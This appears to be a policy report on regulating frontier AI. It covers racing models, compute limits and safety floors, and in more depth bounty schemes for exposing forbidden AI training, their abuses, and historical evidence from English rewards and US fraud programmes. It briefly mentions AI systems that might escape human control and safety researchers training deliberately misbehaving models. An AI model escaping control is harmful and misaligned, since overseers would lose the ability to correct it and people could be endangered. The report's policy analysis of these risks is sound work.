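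When there are more companies, each one spends a larger share of its resources on speed. Spreading the same total resources over more companies therefore makes AGI come sooner and makes it more dangerous. Above a critical number of companies, they keep racing even though AGI has become a bad bet for them. Dziuda explained in an article by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that this happens because a company would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it had taken part, so it might as well try to win.

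Suppose a rival is going to build AGI, with a 30 per cent chance of a catastrophe that would cost a company 100 units even if it stayed out of the race. Staying out is worth −30 units. Joining gives the company an even chance of winning a prize worth 40 units, which it can enjoy only if there is no catastrophe, but the extra haste raises the chance of catastrophe to 35 per cent. Joining is worth −35 + 0.65 × 0.5 × 40, or −22 units, so the company joins. Yet even a company certain to win would expect to lose 9 units, and everyone would be better off if nobody built AGI.

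The critical number also determines whether a compute limit makes AGI safer. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner. With many companies, it also makes AGI more dangerous, so a limit would both delay AGI and make it safer. With few companies, more resources make AGI safer, because the companies spend some of them on safety. A limit would then delay AGI but make it more likely to end in catastrophe when it arrives. Whether the limit backfires overall depends on what safety researchers and governments could achieve in the extra time.

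It is hard to tell which case applies to the real industry. Only a handful of companies are at the frontier, but people disagree about the critical number, the point at which AGI stops being worth having for the companies themselves. Someone who thinks, like Amodei, that the benefits of powerful AI justify continuing has more reason to worry that a compute limit will squeeze out safety work than someone who thinks the companies are making a terrible bet. A legislator could avoid the problem by limiting compute for capability research but not for safety research, as some of the proposals for pacing American developers do.

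The Harris School of Public Policy describes other policies that help in some versions of the model. A government could limit the number of competitors and support those that remain, or run a cautious public project that encourages private companies to slow down too. A company that could convincingly commit to moving slowly should also lead its rivals to slow down.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less hopeful about what one company can achieve by slowing down alone, because its rivals only partly match the slowdown. Gan also compares a mild rule for all companies with a strict one. The comparison assumes that three companies are racing from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, the upper end of the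 range Gan considers. Both figures come from an AI Futures Project scenario and are not forecasts.

Companies in this model normally spend 5 per cent of their compute on safety. Requiring all of them to spend 25 per cent cuts the chance of catastrophe to 53.6 per cent. A shared limit on capability research, set at the level that best serves the companies' joint interests, lengthens the period to 69 months and cuts the chance to 4.1 per cent. The weaker rule reduces the danger but leaves most of it in place, because each company still gains as much as before from speeding up.

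Gan's result depends on safety researchers learning enough in the extra months. If AI systems posed a constant risk over time regardless of their capability, and the jumps to new systems posed none, slowing down would raise the risk by prolonging the exposure.

Paying for faster safety research may not stop the race either. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two companies choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at its own pace. If the hazard is low enough, neither company gains by slowing down alone, so racing remains an equilibrium even if safety research advances almost as fast as the companies can.

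### Choosing how strict to be

These models give little reason to choose a mild rule merely because it creates fewer perverse incentives. In the two-company example, a floor of 1.4 for the specialist has no effect. A floor of 2.2 makes the developer abandon nearly all of its safety work, but the product still becomes safer. Someone who compared the two rules only by how much bad behaviour they caused would choose the lower floor.

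A real regulator wouldn't know exactly how safe products would be without a rule, and that level would change over time. If customers started paying twice as much for safety, the companies in the example would reach a level of 4 on their own. A floor of 3.5 for the specialist, which used to raise safety, would then lower it. So a regulator who writes current good practice into law has to keep raising the standard as practice improves, or apply it to the developer instead of the specialist.

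A floor can also be too high. If the specialist's floor in the example is above 8, no division of the work is profitable and nobody makes the product. That would be a serious loss for medical software, but it may be what the legislator wants for a system that might escape human control. The rule then faces the same objections as any ban, such as that it could drive dangerous work into hiding or let a less careful country take the lead. The models of Laufer and colleagues and of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues don't settle how serious those objections are. A mild rule may still be the better choice if a strict one would have these effects.

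Weak rules have political effects too. In *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, Michael Dickens notes that a weak law might make stronger ones seem more normal, or give politicians an excuse to say they have already dealt with the problem. He finds the evidence unclear either way. He adds that a campaign group gives up little by endorsing a weak bill if no stronger bill is competing with it.

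The main US federal bills put most of their duties on frontier model developers, so they largely avoid the backfire that Laufer and colleagues describe. A legislator who can pass only a weak standard should also put most of the duties on developers, because one that applies only to the companies adapting their models could leave the products less safe than before.

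## How would bounties for exposing forbidden AI work operate, and how could they be abused?

A strict rule gives companies more to gain by cheating, so someone has to catch violators. Governments usually hire inspectors, but they could instead pay anyone who proves that a company broke the rule. The American economist Robin Hanson took this idea furthest with the fine-insured bounty, which he designed for ordinary crime. In 2022 Andrew Quinn suggested using it to deter AI development, and in 2025 a website called Extinction Bounties described in more detail how this might work.

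### Hanson's scheme and its use against AI

In *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime*, Hanson proposes that courts punish nearly every crime with a fine instead of prison. Everyone would have to carry at least a few million dollars of insurance so that someone could always pay. Private bounty hunters would replace police detectives and prosecutors, gathering evidence at their own expense, taking cases to court, and collecting a reward if they won. Hanson's main reason is corruption. Police officers can protect each other by keeping quiet, but bounty hunters could earn rewards by prosecuting any hunter who broke the law.

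In *Bounty Hunter Blackmail*, Hanson explains that, leaving aside the cost of enforcement, the fine should equal the harm divided by the chance of catching the offender. If dumping a load of waste does $10,000 of harm and hunters catch one dumper in four, the fine should be $40,000. Anyone thinking of dumping waste then faces an expected fine of $10,000, the same as the harm.

An insured person still has reasons to obey the law. According to *Who Vouches For You?*, the offender owes the fine, and the insurer pays only if the offender doesn't. The insurer then punishes the offender in whatever way their contract allows. To get a lower premium, a client might accept a curfew or let the insurer read their emails.

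Extinction Bounties would apply the scheme only to research that could cause a global catastrophe. Its proposal, *The Goal*, calls for fines large enough to bankrupt individual researchers, so that they choose other careers. Existing AI models would generally be legal, but training a more powerful one would probably lead to a fine. *What if someone cannot pay an extinction bounty they are guilty for?* argues that the whole population need not buy insurance, since hardly anyone will come close to committing the offence. It leaves open whether software engineers should have to.

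### One case from accusation to payment

Suppose a law forbids training AI models above a certain size. The fine is $50 million, of which the successful accuser gets $10 million. A laboratory applies for insurance against the fine, and the insurer estimates a 2 per cent chance each year that a court will convict the laboratory, so the premium must be at least $1 million a year. The insurer offers to charge only $100,000 if the laboratory shares live records of its chips' activity, because it thinks this would cut the chance to 0.2 per cent. The laboratory is planning an illegal training run, so it refuses and pays the higher premium.

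A technician notices the run and sells a copy of the records to a bounty hunter for $300,000. The hunter spends another $700,000 on experts and lawyers. If several hunters want the same case, they need a rule for who gets it. In *Expand Bounty Hunting*, Hanson suggests using a prediction market, where people bet on the trial's outcome, and giving the case to the first hunter whose odds of winning are high enough.

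The court convicts. The laboratory can pay only $20 million, so the insurer pays the other $30 million and recovers what it can under its contract, perhaps by seizing the laboratory's chips. The hunter gets $10 million, a profit of $9 million, and the government keeps the remaining $40 million. If the court had acquitted, the hunter would have lost the $1 million. Becker and Stigler (1974) proposed in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* that an unsuccessful accuser should also pay the defendant's legal costs.

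A fine doesn't delete the model or stop the laboratory from training another. Extinction Bounties' *How large should an extinction bounty be?* therefore proposes letting bounty hunters file again if the work continues, possibly with a separate fine for each person on each day.

### Why a secret project might leak

A reward of $10 million would tempt many employees to report illegal AI work. Extinction Bounties' *The Gist* argues that with such rewards, someone in a large group would almost certainly do so. If *n* people know about the work, and each independently has a probability *p* of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

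| People who know | Each has a 1% chance of reporting | Each has a 3% chance of reporting |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 26% |
| 30 | 26% | 60% |
| 100 | 63% | 95% |

But colleagues don't decide independently whether to report, because they have the same managers and often the same opinion of whether their work is dangerous. Suppose nobody would report in half of all secret laboratories, while each person in the other half has a 2 per cent chance of reporting. The average chance per person is still 1 per cent, but the chance that a laboratory of 100 people leaks falls from 63 per cent to 43 per cent.

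*The Gist* includes a story in which a drug dealer hears about a new bounty, calls in his two runners, and persuades them to hand over the evidence together and share the reward. This destroys the drug ring, but a boss with that much influence could also have persuaded them to stay silent.

A laboratory can also tell fewer people that a run is illegal. If only ten of its 100 staff know, and each has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of a leak is about 10 per cent. As AI systems do more of the research, a secret project will need fewer people who could report it.

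Competition for the reward has the opposite effect. Only the first person to report gets paid, so an employee who suspects that a colleague is about to talk has a reason to talk first, and one nervous colleague could raise everyone's *p*. The formula is therefore a fair argument that large secret projects are risky under a bounty, but the 63 and 95 per cent figures are too precise to use as forecasts.

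### Hush money

A bounty hunter with good evidence might earn more by hiding it. In Extinction Bounties' *The Catches*, a laboratory facing a $50 million fine, $10 million of which would go to the hunter, offers the hunter $15 million to say nothing. The hunter gains an extra $5 million and the laboratory saves $35 million. Any payment between $10 million and $50 million leaves both better off than a conviction would.

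If the hunter received the whole $50 million fine, there would be no bribe, because the hunter would refuse anything less and the laboratory would offer nothing more. Garoupa and Klerman's *Corruption and Private Law Enforcement* explains that this was Becker and Stigler's main argument for private enforcement. A salaried official gains little from a conviction and so may be open to a bribe, but an enforcer who keeps the entire fine has no reason to take one.

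If the whole fine is paid out as a reward, a laboratory could finish its forbidden model, have a friend report it, and get the $50 million back through the friend. With a $10 million reward, the same trick would cost it $40 million. *The Private Enforcement of Law* (Landes and Posner, 1974) describes a thief who steals $10 at a time and faces a $1,000 fine with a 1 per cent chance of conviction, so the expected punishment is $10 per theft. If the thief can always confess in time to claim the reward, and only has to return the stolen $10, the expected punishment falls to 10 cents.

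Landes and Posner thought a ban on offenders claiming the reward would be hard to enforce, because an offender could hire someone else to make the accusation. Hanson would reduce the fine for offenders who turn themselves in quickly, but pay them no bounty. Extinction Bounties sees letting offenders claim their own bounty as an advantage, because it encourages them to hand over evidence against everyone else involved. That makes sense for breaking up a drug ring, but not for stopping a laboratory that only needs to finish one model.

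Hush money also has practical difficulties. *Bounty Hunter Blackmail* notes that the person asking for it may be bluffing, or recording the conversation as evidence. A hunter can also keep coming back for more, so the offender would want to spread the payments over time. Above all, another hunter may discover the same offence. If there is a 50 per cent chance of that, the first hunter's silence is worth only $25 million to the laboratory. At 80 per cent, it is worth $10 million, no more than the official reward, so neither side gains from a deal. Garoupa and Klerman similarly found that competition between enforcers can eliminate bribery if many of them know about the offence, but not if only one does.

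Hanson would ban private deals when the fine is more than about three times the reward, as it is in the $50 million example. He would also ban most contact between hunters and insurers, although this would prevent a hunter who saw a crime coming from selling the insurer a warning. He might still let amateurs make private deals, since someone who comes across evidence by chance spends very little on looking for it. That exception would be a mistake for AI, because the person most likely to come across evidence is an employee, and an employee who takes $15 million to stay quiet lets the dangerous project continue.

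Insurers could cause the same problem. In Extinction Bounties' *The Forward*, an insurance company secretly buys evidence of unsafe building work at a start-up. It uses the evidence to set its premiums, but doesn't go public because it doesn't have enough proof for an open-and-shut case. Insurers refuse to cover the start-up's new employees without aggressive monitoring, so people won't take jobs there and it goes bankrupt. The insurer's staff then reportedly sell the evidence to the start-up's founder at a large profit. The story is meant to show how well insurance deters bad behaviour. But an insurer loses money when a court convicts its client, whether or not the client is dangerous, so it gains if the client hides its work better as well as if the client works more safely.

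### Too many hunters, or too few

Landes and Posner argued that even honest bounty hunters would investigate too much. For people who care only about the expected fine, a 1 per cent chance of losing $100 million deters as well as the certainty of losing $1 million, and the government needs far fewer investigators. But if the hunters keep the fines, a $100 million fine attracts more of them. They will keep spending on investigations until the chance of conviction is well above 1 per cent, paying for detection that the large fine was supposed to make unnecessary. A reward smaller than the fine would discourage them, but an offender could then offer a hunter more than the reward to keep quiet and still pay less than the fine.

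For very harmful activities, Polinsky (1979), in *Private versus Public Enforcement of Fines*, reached the opposite conclusion. He proved that if fines can deter nearly everyone, public enforcement is better once the harm is large enough, even if it costs much more. Suppose it costs $200 million a year to watch for secret AI training well enough to deter everyone. Bounty hunters who keep the full $50 million fine from each conviction need four convictions a year to break even, but if the deterrent works, there are no convictions and they earn nothing. Some of them leave the business, and secret training becomes attractive again. A government can keep paying inspectors who find nothing. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* strengthens this argument for the case of a single private enforcer.

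Polinsky's result fits AI better than Landes and Posner's, because a gap in enforcement could be disastrous and the cost of a few extra investigators is small by comparison. However, both papers compare bounty hunters with an ideal public agency, and a real agency might perform worse.

An insurer has to worry only about offences that bounty hunters might expose, so if the hunters gave up, the risk of a fine would fall and the insurer would have less reason to watch its clients. Insurers might still keep watching, because clients pay premiums every year whether or not anyone breaks the law.

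Polinsky found that a suitable reward, which may be larger than the fine, could bring enforcement by competing bounty hunters very close to the ideal level. A reward would not always work with a single private enforcer, who would hold back because catching more offenders today leaves fewer to catch tomorrow.

### Offences that hunters help to create

A reward larger than the fine gives hunters a reason to arrange offences. If the fine is $50 million and the reward is $60 million, a hunter could pay a laboratory $55 million to break the rule, and each would gain $5 million. Garoupa and Klerman call this collusion. A legislature can prevent it by capping the reward at the fine, though this also rules out part of Polinsky's remedy.

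A hunter could instead trick the laboratory, for example by posing as an investor, offering to fund a forbidden training run, and then reporting it. Landes and Posner thought such entrapment would seldom pay, because it is already a legal defence. The laboratory would still have to prove who the investor was working for.

Hunters may also let an offence happen. Landes and Posner note that a completed crime usually carries a heavier penalty than an attempt, so a hunter who keeps the fine earns more by waiting, though a rival may claim it first. Hanson admits the problem and suspects it is best to give up on hunters helping with prevention when the gap between fine and reward has to be large.

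Letting hunters wait may be acceptable for burglary, but it is a serious flaw in a scheme for halting AI. Once a laboratory has finished training a dangerous model, someone could copy it or lose control of it. Two of the proposed rules make waiting more attractive. Hanson would let the reward grow with the time since the crime, to encourage hunters to pursue difficult cases. Extinction Bounties would allow repeated fines, so a hunter might earn more from a laboratory that stayed open for a week than from one that closed at once. A law could reverse this incentive by paying the most for exposing a training run before it starts and less as the run goes on. Courts would then have to convict people for preparations, which are harder to prove.

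### False accusations

The main protection against false accusations is that bounty hunters are paid only if there is a conviction. Landes and Posner add that true claims are generally cheaper to prove than false ones, so framing an innocent person would usually be unprofitable. They also note that salaried police officers and prosecutors sometimes frame people, and see no good reason to expect bounty hunters to do so more often.

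A very large reward makes weak cases worth bringing. Suppose an accuser has only a 2 per cent chance of persuading a court to award $10 million, and bringing the case costs $50,000. The expected reward is $200,000, so the accusation is worth making. If a losing accuser also had to pay $500,000 towards the defendant's costs, the accuser would lose $340,000 on average. Becker and Stigler's rule would therefore strongly discourage weak cases, but only if accusers can pay. Hanson's scheme addresses this by making bounty hunters liable for the harm they cause and requiring them, like everyone else, to carry insurance.

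Hanson also thinks society could drop juries and lower the standard of proof if competing bounty hunters were less likely than police to collude with judges. This would convict more of the guilty at a lower cost, but it would also make false accusations more likely to succeed.

Wrongful punishment also weakens the deterrent. If a guilty researcher has a 60 per cent chance of being fined and an innocent one a 10 per cent chance, obeying the law reduces the risk by only 50 percentage points.

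In an online exchange about placing bounties on AI researchers, a critic asked how an innocent person could defend themselves. The critic knew some theorems, wrote some code and talked about AI papers, but had never tried to train a new system, and saw no way to prove this without letting investigators search their home and computers. The proposer's harsher answer was that if anything could justify punishing some innocent people, preventing unsafe AI would. The proposer actually believed a milder answer, that the critic could give up these activities and find other work or hobbies within a few months.

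A court could partly meet the critic's objection by making the accuser prove the offence, as courts normally do. But the critic warned that anyone could use the bounty against people they disliked, and that AI safety researchers would be easy targets because they are a small and unusual group. The proposer suggested a coarse test, such as whether someone gets paid for AI-related work, and accepted that it would catch some of the wrong people. The critic replied that a coarser test would give more power to anyone wanting to abuse it.

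The proposer's willingness to punish innocent people answers only one of these objections. A fine on a harmless programmer is part of *C*, the policy's other costs, and preventing a large enough catastrophe would outweigh it. But if accusations drive out people working to make AI safe, catastrophe becomes more likely. That increase is part of *b*, the risk added by perverse responses, and the worse the catastrophe would be, the more it counts against the bounty.

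### The chilling of safety research

Safety researchers might also stop working even if nobody accuses them. They often have to train models, sometimes deliberately to behave badly, so they can learn to detect and correct that behaviour. If they can't tell what the law forbids, their safest course is to do something else. *The Catches* attributes this danger to large fines combined with poorly defined violations. Yet *The Goal* recommends leaving the definition of the offence "a little fuzzy".

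A vague rule is useful because a company can't stay just below a limit that the law doesn't specify, but it works best if someone sensible decides when to enforce it. Landes and Posner argue that nearly every law forbids some conduct that legislators never meant to stop, because they can't foresee every case. Police officers and building inspectors deal with this by ignoring harmless violations, but a bounty hunter has no reason to ignore a violation that would earn a bounty.

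Hanson considers this an advantage, because officials can also use their discretion to protect their friends. For AI, though, it means a hunter would pursue a university group that broke the rule by accident as eagerly as a company secretly building something dangerous. The university group might even be the better target if it had published its methods and kept good records.

Insurance could make the imbalance worse. A 1 per cent yearly chance of a $50 million fine adds at least $500,000 to the annual premium, which a large AI company could afford but a small safety group could not. Extinction Bounties' *But Who Would Insure a Criminal?* predicts that insurers would protect honest clients from ruinous accusations. An insurer could charge a careful group less after inspecting its work, but if the law is vague, the insurer won't know how a court would rule either.

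Landes and Posner discuss two remedies. Legislators could write a more precise law, which takes more work and may still leave loopholes. Or an official body could interpret the law first and let hunters bring only the kinds of case it had approved. In an AI scheme, this body could also approve safety experiments in advance and protect the researchers from later claims. This would reduce the chilling effect but bring back the official discretion that Hanson wanted to avoid.

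### Fines that nobody can pay

Hanson's formula produces absurd fines for a threat to everyone alive. Extinction Bounties values each life at $10 million, in line with US government figures, and multiplies this by 8.2 billion people. Work with a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction does $82 billion of expected harm, and work with a one-in-ten chance does $8.2 quadrillion. These figures leave out future generations. The fine would equal the expected harm if hunters caught every offender, and would have to be double that if they caught only half.

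No insurer could cover the fine for a one-in-a-million chance of extinction. *The Forward* cites airline insurance as an example of insurers covering very large losses, and puts the cost of a crash that kills 200 to 300 people at more than $100 million. The fine would be about 800 times that. A developer who could pay no more than $100 million would pay for only about 0.1 per cent of the expected harm. Raising the fine further would have no effect, because the developer would already have lost everything.

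Extinction Bounties accepts that nobody could pay such fines, but argues that much smaller ones would be enough. It suggests about $1 million per person, which courts could impose again every day. A laboratory with 100 staff could owe $100 million a day. People with the skills to build advanced AI have many other well-paid career options, so they have little reason to risk bankruptcy. For those who still can't pay, the site proposes ordinary prison.

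This is plausible for most employees, but it changes the purpose of the fine. In Hanson's scheme, an insurer and its client weigh an activity's benefits against its full cost to society, and go ahead if the benefits are greater. A $1 million fine is far too small to make them do that for research that endangers everyone alive. Instead, it works as a ban that threatens people's careers, so a legislature must decide in advance which AI research to forbid. Insurers can then help catch people who break the ban, but the legislature can't use their premiums to judge how dangerous the research is.

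A ban enforced this way would also be weakest against the most determined or best-protected developers. Someone who believes their AI will save the world may accept bankruptcy, and a rich backer may promise to pay the fines. A government running a secret programme could forbid its courts to hear the case.

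## What happened when governments paid people to catch offenders?

No government has tried a fine-insured bounty, but governments have for centuries paid private people to catch offenders. Eighteenth-century England offered rewards so large that some men framed innocent people to collect them. The United States now pays far larger sums to people who expose fraud, but researchers have found much less evidence of fabrication in these cases.

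### England's rewards for convicting robbers

In the 1690s England had no professional police and no public prosecutors. Victims of serious crimes had a legal duty to prosecute, but many didn't, because a trial took time and money and might end in a hanging. In 1692 Parliament offered £40 to anyone who caught a highway robber and prosecuted him to conviction. The captor also got the robber's horse and arms, according to London Lives' *Prosecutors and Litigants*. Later acts extended the £40 reward to cover burglars, coiners and other offenders, and from 1720 a series of royal proclamations added £100 for street robberies in and around London. The rewards for one London robber could therefore total £140, about what an artisan's family spent in three and a half years.

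*Blood Money and the Bloody Code* (Clayton and Shoemaker, 2022) examines the records of 2,251 of these rewards and concludes that they led more people to prosecute. When the extra £100 was on offer, over two-thirds more defendants stood trial for highway robbery at the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court. Some of that increase may reflect more robberies, since the government offered the extra money by proclamation when it thought robbery was rising. After Parliament ended the £40 rewards in 1818, the three main offences they had covered fell from 10.5 to 6.8 per cent of the court's trials.

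The money also changed verdicts. Jurors often convicted thieves of a lesser offence to spare them a death sentence, but the government paid the reward only for a conviction on the full charge, so witnesses had a reason to press for a full conviction. Between 1720 and 1751, juries found 52.8 per cent of accused highway robbers guilty as charged, compared with 32.6 per cent of all defendants. About half of the people London's courts condemned to death were hanged.

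Courts usually split a reward among several people, with a median of seven. A few men, known as thief-takers, collected rewards repeatedly. The most famous was Jonathan Wild, who charged victims a fee for finding their stolen goods. His own gang had stolen the goods, according to carolineld (2009), a blog on the history of south-east London. Wild also turned in rivals and disloyal associates for the rewards, and helped to prosecute as many as 150 thieves before he was hanged in 1725.

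### The MacDaniel gang

In July 1754 a gang of thief-takers led by Stephen MacDaniel persuaded two youths, Peter Kelly and John Ellis, to rob a man at Deptford. The victim, James Salmon, belonged to the gang. A court condemned the youths to death. They won a reprieve after a high constable, Joseph Cox, exposed the plot at the Kent assizes that August. In February 1756 an Old Bailey jury convicted four of the gang of conspiracy.

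Cox had also uncovered a worse case. London Lives, a history of the eighteenth-century city, describes how the gang accused a man called Joshua Kidden of robbing one of its associates, Mary Jones. Kidden was hanged in February 1754, still insisting he was innocent. In June 1756 a jury convicted MacDaniel, Jones and a third member, John Berry, of murdering him by perjury. The three were sentenced to death, but the authorities never executed them, perhaps because they doubted that perjury could legally be murder, or feared what the gang would reveal about officials who had worked with it.

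The trials therefore proved one staged robbery and one wrongful hanging. *Hone's interesting history of the memorable blood conspiracy* claimed that the gang's testimony had sent seventy people to their deaths and that the gang had received £1,720 from the Treasury. In an 1818 speech in Parliament, recorded in Hansard, the reforming MP Henry Bennet said MacDaniel had admitted giving evidence that helped convict seventy people. Even if that is true, some of the seventy may have been guilty.

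Historians disagree about how common such frauds were. Ruth Paley, who studied London's thief-takers of the 1740s and 1750s, thinks corruption was endemic. Clayton and Shoemaker found little evidence of it beyond the known scandals, though they admit that trial records are a poor source for it. They also found that more than nine in ten people who shared rewards between 1728 and 1733 did so at only one court session. Most of those whose role they could identify were victims and ordinary witnesses. The rewards also provided much of the income of the Bow Street Runners, whom many historians consider the first modern detectives.

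The government stopped offering the extra £100 in 1752, partly over fears that it encouraged perjury and made jurors reluctant to convict. The £40 rewards continued for more than sixty years after the MacDaniel scandal, until new conspiracies were exposed in the 1810s. Bennet told Parliament in 1818 that young thieves stayed free until they were "worth their weight", meaning that they had committed a crime that carried a £40 reward. He also complained that guilty people went free because defence lawyers asked witnesses what they would earn from a conviction. Bennet proposed paying the expenses of prosecutors and witnesses instead, whether or not the jury convicted, and Parliament abolished the automatic rewards that year.

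### Bounty hunters and missing defendants

Bail in the United States allows a direct comparison between private and police pursuit. A defendant awaiting trial can borrow the bail money from a commercial bond dealer. If the defendant misses court, the dealer typically has 90 to 180 days to bring them back before losing the money, and may hire a bounty hunter. Other defendants are released on a promise to return, or after leaving some money with the court. If they disappear, finding them is mainly the police's job.

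Helland and Tabarrok (2004), in *The Fugitive*, compared these groups using records of felony defendants in large urban counties between 1988 and 1996. A raw comparison could mislead, because judges decide who needs bail and bond dealers choose their clients. The researchers therefore used each defendant's charge, criminal record, age, sex and county to estimate how likely a judge was to choose each type of release. They then compared defendants with almost identical probabilities who had received different types of release.

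| Bond dealer compared with | Chance of missing court | Chance of still being missing a year later, among those who missed court |
|---|---|---|
| Release on a promise | 7.3 points lower | 17 points lower |
| Small deposit with the court | 3.9 points lower | 15.5 points lower |
| Full bail in cash | No significant difference | 25.6 points lower |

These effects are large. Of the defendants who were released on a promise to appear and then missed court, 32 per cent were still missing after a year, so a cut of 17 percentage points is about half of that rate.

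Bond dealers might still have picked more reliable clients in ways that the records don't capture. To check this, Helland and Tabarrok compared how often defendants were arrested for another crime before trial, assuming that a less reliable group would have more arrests. The rates for matched defendants released through bond dealers and on a mere promise differed by only 0.7 percentage points. Helland and Tabarrok also looked at people who had been released on a promise and were then arrested again. Of those released on a second promise, 8 per cent became long-term fugitives from the first case, compared with under 2 per cent of those who had a bond dealer the second time, although this comparison covers only 325 people.

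Much of the bounty hunters' advantage came from putting more effort into the search than police did. Police departments had huge backlogs and gave missing defendants a low priority. California had more than 2.5 million unserved arrest warrants at the end of 1998. The study is good evidence that private pursuers with money at stake do better than police who have largely given up, but it doesn't show that they would outperform a police unit with the same time and budget.

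It also doesn't count the harm that bounty hunters do. They can break into a defendant's home without a warrant, and some states barely regulate them. Hammill (2022) describes how five members of a paramilitary group in Montana kicked in a man's door at night in 2017 and seized him at gunpoint in front of his wife and their four-year-old.

Bounty hunters have little reason to frame anyone, because a court has already named the person they are looking for and can easily check whether that person has come back. Someone hunting for secret AI training would first have to find out whether an offence had happened. The bail study is therefore weak evidence of how well bounties would detect forbidden AI work. It is more useful as evidence about insurers, whose role in Hanson's scheme would be much like that of bond dealers in bail. Dealers make clients check in, ask relatives to guarantee the loan,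 and remind a defendant's mother of the court date if she has put up her house.

### Rewards for exposing fraud

Fraud is a closer comparison, because outsiders often don't know that it has happened. The US False Claims Act, which dates from the Civil War, lets a private person sue a company that has cheated the federal government. If the suit succeeds, that person usually gets 15 to 30 per cent of the money. Whistleblowers filed a record 1,297 suits in the year to September 2025. The Justice Department reported more than $6.8 billion in settlements and judgments under the Act that year, also a record, up from $2.9 billion the year before. The total includes money from cases that whistleblowers didn't bring and large judgments that companies were appealing.

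The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, has a similar programme under a law of 2010. It pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects in cases where the penalties exceed $1 million. By September 2024 it had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people, including $255 million in the final year. The programme has helped to generate over $6 billion in penalties in a decade, according to IAPS's *Issue Brief*. (IAPS, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is a think tank.)

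The government might have caught some of these companies without offering rewards, so large totals don't prove that rewards expose hidden fraud. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales tested this more directly in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), which traced who first exposed each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17 per cent of them, auditors 10 per cent and the SEC only 7 per cent.

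Healthcare companies often bill the government, so whistleblowers can claim a reward under the False Claims Act. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in healthcare, compared with 14 per cent in industries where rewards were generally unavailable. Healthcare differs from other industries in many ways, so the rewards may not explain the whole gap. But employees had reason to want compensation. In 82 per cent of the cases with a named employee, the whistleblower reported being fired, leaving under pressure or losing important responsibilities.

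### False reports, entrapment and delay

In 2014 British financial regulators advised against paying whistleblowers, warning that rewards could encourage malicious reports and entrapment. Theo Nyreröd and Giancarlo Spagnolo reviewed such objections in *Myths and Numbers on Whistleblower Rewards* (2021) and found little evidence for them in the American record. Spagnolo has long argued in favour of rewards, but other researchers have reached compatible results. Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos found that stronger financial incentives under the False Claims Act led to more lawsuits. The share of suits that the government joined also rose, when it should have fallen if the money had mainly attracted baseless claims.

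Many reports are still worthless. The SEC received nearly 25,000 tips in the year to September 2024, and two people sent more than 14,000 of them. The Justice Department declines to join most suits under the False Claims Act, though some of these have merit and a few succeed without its help. Most worthless tips take up officials' time but do little harm to the accused, because officials discard them before anyone makes a public accusation.

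Entrapment seems rare, though people who took part in an offence do collect rewards. Bradley Birkenfeld, a banker at UBS in Switzerland, helped a wealthy American hide money from the tax authorities and served over two years in prison for it. In 2012 the US tax agency paid him $104 million for exposing the bank's scheme. The payment would be much harder to justify if Birkenfeld had invented the scheme in order to report it, but he had not, and without an insider like him the government might have learned much less.

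Delay in reporting is harder to study, because researchers would have to know when the whistleblower first noticed the offence. An employee whose reward depends on the size of the fraud could earn more by letting it grow. The False Claims Act counteracts this by generally paying only the first person to file, and the SEC can reduce an award if the whistleblower waited unreasonably long. Neither rule prevents delay after the report, and False Claims Act suits often stay secret for years while the government investigates. That is tolerable when a hospital has overbilled, but it would be far too slow to stop a three-month training run.

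In a 2020 laboratory study, Lydia Mechtenberg, Gerd Muehlheusser and Andreas Roider had volunteers play managers, employees and prosecutors. When employees could easily get legal protection from dismissal by saying they believed a manager had broken the law, they made more true reports but also more false ones. The false reports made prosecutors less willing to investigate, which weakened the deterrent. Requiring some factual basis for a report reduced the problem. The experiment tested protection rather than payment, so false reports can also be a problem for schemes that don't pay.

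Small rewards can also backfire. In a 2010 survey experiment, Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel asked employees how they would react to misconduct under different laws. When employees found the misconduct morally offensive, a low reward could make them less willing to report it than no reward, apparently because they then saw reporting as a poorly paid job rather than a duty. This is compatible with the results of Dyck and his co-authors, who studied awards large enough to change a person's life.

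### Why framing paid in England

England's rewards and the American fraud programmes share a safeguard that people often recommend, paying only after the accuser has won. MacDaniel's gang received nothing until a jury convicted, but this didn't protect Kidden because the gang could secure a conviction by lying in court. The two systems' other safeguards differ much more.

| | English robbery rewards | American fraud rewards |
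|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Testimony, often from people who would share the reward | Invoices, accounts and emails, as well as testimony |
| Checks before trial | A magistrate and a grand jury, with few means of investigating | Investigation by the Justice Department or the SEC |
| Risk for a false accuser | Prosecution, if someone exposed the lie | Prosecution for lying to the SEC; legal costs for a frivolous suit |
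| Usual defendant | A poor person, often without a lawyer | A company with lawyers |
| Penalty | Death | Money |

Documents probably do the most to prevent false accusations. Two thief-takers who agreed on a story could invent a robbery, because a real one in a dark street left little trace. A nurse who wanted to invent a billing fraud would have to produce invoices that matched the hospital's accounts, the government's payments and the patients' records. Large AI training runs are more like billing, because they leave electricity bills, chip logs and cloud invoices. But an accusation about what a researcher was planning, or about a few experiments on a home computer, might rest mostly on one person's word.

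Official screening also keeps out people who have no new information. In the early 1940s, some people copied the government's criminal charges against companies and filed them as False Claims Act suits to claim a share of the money recovered. The Supreme Court allowed this in 1943, and Congress quickly changed the law to stop it. The new rules were so strict that they also shut out people with valuable information, and suits became rare until Congress loosened the rules in 1986. American programmes now generally require whistleblowers to provide something that officials and the public didn't already know.

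The record doesn't show how much each safeguard mattered, because England lacked nearly all of them at once. The type of defendant may also explain part of the difference. A company facing a large fine can pay experts to expose a forged invoice, whereas Kidden faced a capital charge and had little means of challenging his accusers. A bounty on AI companies would resemble the American programmes. One that fined individual researchers into bankruptcy, as Extinction Bounties proposes, would leave defendants closer to Kidden's position, although they wouldn't risk being hanged.

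### A reward for reporting smuggled chips

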